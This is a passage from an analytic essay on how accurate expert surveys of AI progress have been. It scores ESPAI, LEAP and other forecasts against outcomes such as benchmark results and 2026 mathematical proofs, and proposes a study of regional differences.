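A better study would record where people grew up, where they earned each degree, where they work now and when they moved. It would recruit from Chinese, Japanese and Korean journals and conferences as well as English-language ones, and report countries separately where samples are large enough. It would be most useful to compare four groups: people who studied and work in Asia, people who studied in Asia and work in North America, people from North America who stayed there, and Europeans who moved to North America.

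The organisers would also need to vary the questionnaire at random. Bilingual respondents would receive it in either English or their first language, with a translation that spells out the milestone and avoids 通用人工智能, which has two meanings. Half of the sample would see a list of difficult tasks before estimating when HLMI will arrive. Everyone would also answer a few forecasting questions unrelated to AI, such as when fusion power will supply a tenth of a country's electricity, so that the organisers could check whether some groups give early dates or high percentages for everything.

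| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Expectations formed while growing up | Emigrants from Asia give early dates however long ago they left |
| Influence of current surroundings | Emigrants' dates move towards those of their new colleagues |
| Selection of people who move | European emigrants also give earlier dates than Europeans who stayed |
| Subfield or employer | The gap disappears among people with the same kind of work |
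| Language | Bilingual people give different dates in their two languages |
| Habits with numbers | The same gap appears on questions unrelated to AI |
| Different readings of "every task" | The gap shrinks when everyone sees the list of difficult tasks |

Judging by how much individual answers varied in 2016, such a study would need about 100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.6-fold difference in predicted waits, which is roughly the gap in the later surveys. It would need about 400 in each group to detect an explanation that accounts for half of that gap. The 2023 ESPAI had 624 Asian-educated respondents who estimated when HLMI would arrive, but if the same proportion had emigrated as in 2019, fewer than 200 of them worked in Asia.

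Even a study of this size would compare different people at a single point in time, and those who emigrate may differ from those who stay in ways that no questionnaire measures. The organisers could reduce this problem by surveying final-year students in Asia before any of them emigrate, then surveying the same people five years later. If those who emigrated had already given earlier dates as students than those who stayed, selection would explain at least part of the gap.

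## How accurate have the forecasts been so far?

Nobody can score the main forecasts yet, because HLMI has not arrived and most of the dates by which experts gave it a 50% chance are still decades away. Even its arrival wouldn't settle how accurate they were, since a 50% chance by 2047 is compatible with arrival in 2035 or in 2080. HLMI can arrive only once, and we need forecasts of many events to check whether about half of those given a 50% chance happen on time.

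A few of the earliest dates have passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave their version of HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, and the 2016 ESPAI respondents gave theirs a 10% chance by 2025. Neither arrived by its date, an outcome the respondents had considered 90% likely. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The 10% forecasts each receive a penalty of 0.01, while a 50% forecast would have received 0.25. The dates that have passed therefore count heavily only against people who were confident that HLMI would come very soon.

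Forecasts of nearer milestones are a better check on accuracy. There are dozens of these milestones, many of the forecast dates have passed, and the same people often forecast both the milestones and HLMI.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They concluded that experts' predictions looked much like non-experts' predictions and like older ones that had already failed. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years away.

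A 2012 study compared the dates that experts and the public gave for the arrival of human-level AI. It could not measure which group was more accurate, because human-level AI had not arrived by then. At most, the similarity between their answers could show that expertise made little difference to them. Even so, people often cite the study as a finding about accuracy. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University as saying that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", and describes the 2012 research as finding that experts were no more accurate than the public.

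The study's comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. Katja Grace reported in 2016 that it came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The data are also weak because they consist of public statements, and people who announce a date in public tend to expect AI sooner than similar people who answer a survey. The study is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers know no more than anyone else, but its failed predictions are still a good reason to distrust confident early dates.

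### How the ESPAI tasks turned out

ESPAI respondents also date a long list of narrower tasks, which count as "feasible" once a leading laboratory could manage them within a year.

A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, though it may have been feasible a year earlier. The lack of a demonstration is much weaker evidence that a task is infeasible, because perhaps no laboratory thought it worth the money. There is also no official list of outcomes. Grace and colleagues kept the 2016 tasks in the later questionnaires whether or not they considered them already achieved. The outcomes in this table are therefore judgements based on well-known public results.

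| Task | Round | 50% chance by | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | Early 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | Early 2022 | No robot could do this by then | Expected too soon |
| Assemble any LEGO set with ordinary robot hardware | 2016 | Late 2024 | No robot could do this by then | Expected too soon |
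| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2016 | Early 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper in 2025 | About 25 years too late |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | 2023 | 2028 at the latest | Probably feasible by the end of 2025 | Up to 3 years too late |
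| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 | About 24 years too late |

Respondents overestimated progress in robotics, were fairly accurate about games, predicted writing and coding milestones a few years too late, and were off by decades on mathematics. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, researchers expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years. Only two of those 20, folding laundry and assembling LEGO, needed a robot, and neither was achieved by its forecast date. Each 2016 forecast came from only 24 to 52 people, so an error of a year or two means little.

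The 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and they said the same of fine-tuning a language model. That year has not arrived, but both tasks now look easy for systems that can work on software for hours at a time. Respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks in that round at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

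Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks across the rounds and found that researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15 of them than researchers in 2016 had, even though they gave an earlier date for HLMI. Some of this shift comes from the method rather than from disappointment with progress. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it can't represent the belief that something has already happened. The forecast for poker was early 2020 in the first round, but in the 2023 round it had to be later than October 2023, even if every respondent thought machines had mastered the game years before.

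### The mathematics forecasts

The largest known misses concern the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The median forecast in the next round, in December 2024, was even later, at about 2054, as Todd reports.

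Other forecasters expected a solution sooner, though their questions had looser or stricter criteria. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. That question required an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

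In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

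Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began with an easier mathematical setting, then steered the search to another where two ideas might be combined. Alpöge says a key step near the end came from Claude.

The Riemann proof clearly meets LEAP's condition, which requires only substantial help from AI. It does not meet the Metaculus condition, because Alpöge guided the work and the proof is not in a journal. ESPAI's wording is stricter than LEAP's but looser than Metaculus's. A strict reader could say the proof doesn't count because a person steered it, but Todd counts OpenAI's result in September and adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

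LEAP's median expert gave the event a 60% chance and it happened, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The timing was more surprising. If the chance was the same every year, 60% over the fifteen years to 2040 implies only about 6% in the first year. On the same assumption, the 2024 ESPAI's median wait of thirty years implies about a 4% chance within the 21 months that it actually took. Events with a 4% chance do happen, so one such miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless.

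Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had given a 7% chance by December 2027, and attributes the error to expecting that new insights would be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers. Forecasters who gave low probabilities also pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is a sensible base rate for human mathematicians, but it gave little information about what AI would do.

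The 2016 survey's milestone of AI routinely choosing and proving theorems fit for the top journals has not been met, at least on a strict reading. Respondents in 2016 gave it even odds by about 2059, and those in 2023 by 2045. The results of autumn 2026 come close, decades early, but the milestone requires AI to choose the problems, and people chose the most famous of these long ago.

### Benchmarks, revenue and jobs

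Forecasts for the end of a particular year are easier to score fairly, because they can turn out too high or too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 from an AI Digest survey. Most of the measures were benchmarks (standard sets of test problems).

| Measure | Median forecast | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
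| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters did much worse on revenue, which they underestimated by nearly half, and they expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. Many also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the benchmarks, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did.

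The AI Digest recruited these forecasters mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were not typical of AI researchers. Their good forecasts of benchmark results suggest that enthusiasts can forecast a year ahead quite well, but are weak evidence of how well the researchers who answer ESPAI can forecast.

Todd compared forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress. Todd was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel but predicted that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected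 OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, expecting progress slightly too soon. According to Todd, things they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months. Leaders rarely attach probabilities to their statements, so nobody can score them as strictly as panelists' numerical forecasts.

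Forecasts about the wider economy held up best. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. They also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, not far below the actual figure of 5.7%.

LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts of AI's ability to complete software tasks quickly went out of date. Experts expected that by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete tasks that take humans 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a new model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

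The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from an older tournament, which 169 people answered in 2022. On three AI benchmarks and the date of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which the superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely.

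Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had expected too much progress in some green technologies, such as cheap hydrogen, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

### Should these errors move the human-level date?

The argument for an earlier date is that people probably judge the pace of progress in the same way for every AI forecast. The researchers who put a Millennium Prize solution at 2050 were part of the same sample that put HLMI at 2047, and the solution came more than twenty years before either date. If their sense of pace was badly wrong for mathematics, it may be wrong for HLMI too. Placing the solution after HLMI makes little sense if HLMI covers every task, but it suggests that they thought of solving such a problem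 as one of the last things machines would learn.

Logically, though, HLMI depends on the slowest task. If T₁, T₂ and so on up to Tₙ are the dates at which machines master each task, then

HLMI date = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

and an early success changes the result only if that task would have been the last, or if it tells us something about the others. Suppose machines were going to master mathematics in 2050 and house wiring in 2047. Solving mathematics in 2026 moves HLMI from 2050 to 2047, and no further unless wiring gets easier too. The laundry and LEGO forecasts are a warning here, since researchers expected robots to improve faster than they did.

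Readers can also easily overcorrect the forecasts. The 2023 respondents expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a famous mathematical problem, but waited about three. If their 24-year wait for HLMI had shrunk in the same proportion, HLMI would have arrived in the middle of 2026.

The early record of long-range forecasts is also misleading, because a forecast of 2054 can be proved wrong by 2026 only if the event comes early. If other milestones forecast for the 2050s take until 2090, nobody will know for decades. A list of surprises among distant milestones will therefore always make it look at first as if forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. This problem doesn't affect forecasts with a fixed deadline, such as those for benchmarks at the end of 2026, but Todd found that most people underestimated progress there too.

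It is harder to judge how well benchmark scores reflect performance on real work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong thing can consistently expect both rapid benchmark gains and a late date for HLMI. The results for 2025 fit this. People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

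Even forecasters who predict early dates have doubts about such measures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they had been using the length of tasks AI can complete to predict when coding will be fully automated. They call the method's weaknesses "huge", because nobody knows what length would be enough, or whether any length would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

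The accurate forecasts for GDP and employment are only weak evidence that HLMI will arrive later, because HLMI doesn't depend on adoption. GDP and employment can stay much the same while companies work out how to use a new system. Revenue is a better sign of usefulness, because customers pay for what helps them, and the revenue forecasts were much too low.

The most accurate short-range forecasters may not be the people whose long-range views deserve the most trust. In the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasts of catastrophic risks by 2100. Those questions were about risk rather than dates, but the difficulty is similar, because a person can be good at predicting next year's test scores and have no special insight into the 2040s.

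On balance, the errors justify earlier dates for mathematics, programming and similar work, where they have been large and progress has mostly come sooner than forecast. They justify a smaller change to the date for HLMI, which also requires physical work, where progress has been slower than forecast. No formula gives the size of that change, but many people moved their dates earlier in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects examples from forecasters and commentators, and includes a section on the many sceptics. METR's report measured how fast AI research itself was speeding up, which is more direct evidence than a benchmark score.

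### Has anyone scored the forecasts by region?

No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of Asian and Western researchers' forecasts. The 2016 regional figures cover only high-level machine intelligence, full automation of labour and four jobs, and only the forecast for retail sales allows even a slight test. People who had studied in Asia gave full automation of that job a 50% chance by 2026, while those who had studied in North America gave it a 50% chance by 2036. Machines can't yet do a shop assistant's whole job better and more cheaply than a person. If the groups' probability curves are roughly exponential, the Asian group gave full automation about a 51% chance by December 2026 and the North American group about 30%, so their Brier penalties are 0.26 and 0.09.

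One job and such small groups are too little evidence to tell which region forecasts better. The two groups' dates for truck driving are too close together to show which was more accurate, and their dates for surgeons and AI researchers are decades away. The 2016 paper doesn't break down the mathematics forecasts by region, although these had the largest overall errors.

The 2023 answers would allow a better test. Each task received about 250 estimates. If the regions answered in the same proportions as for HLMI, roughly 95 came from people who had studied in Asia and 65 from people who had studied in North America. The organisers could compare the two groups' accuracy on every task with a clear outcome, including the robotics tasks, where early forecasts were wrong, and the mathematics tasks, where early forecasts were more accurate than late ones.
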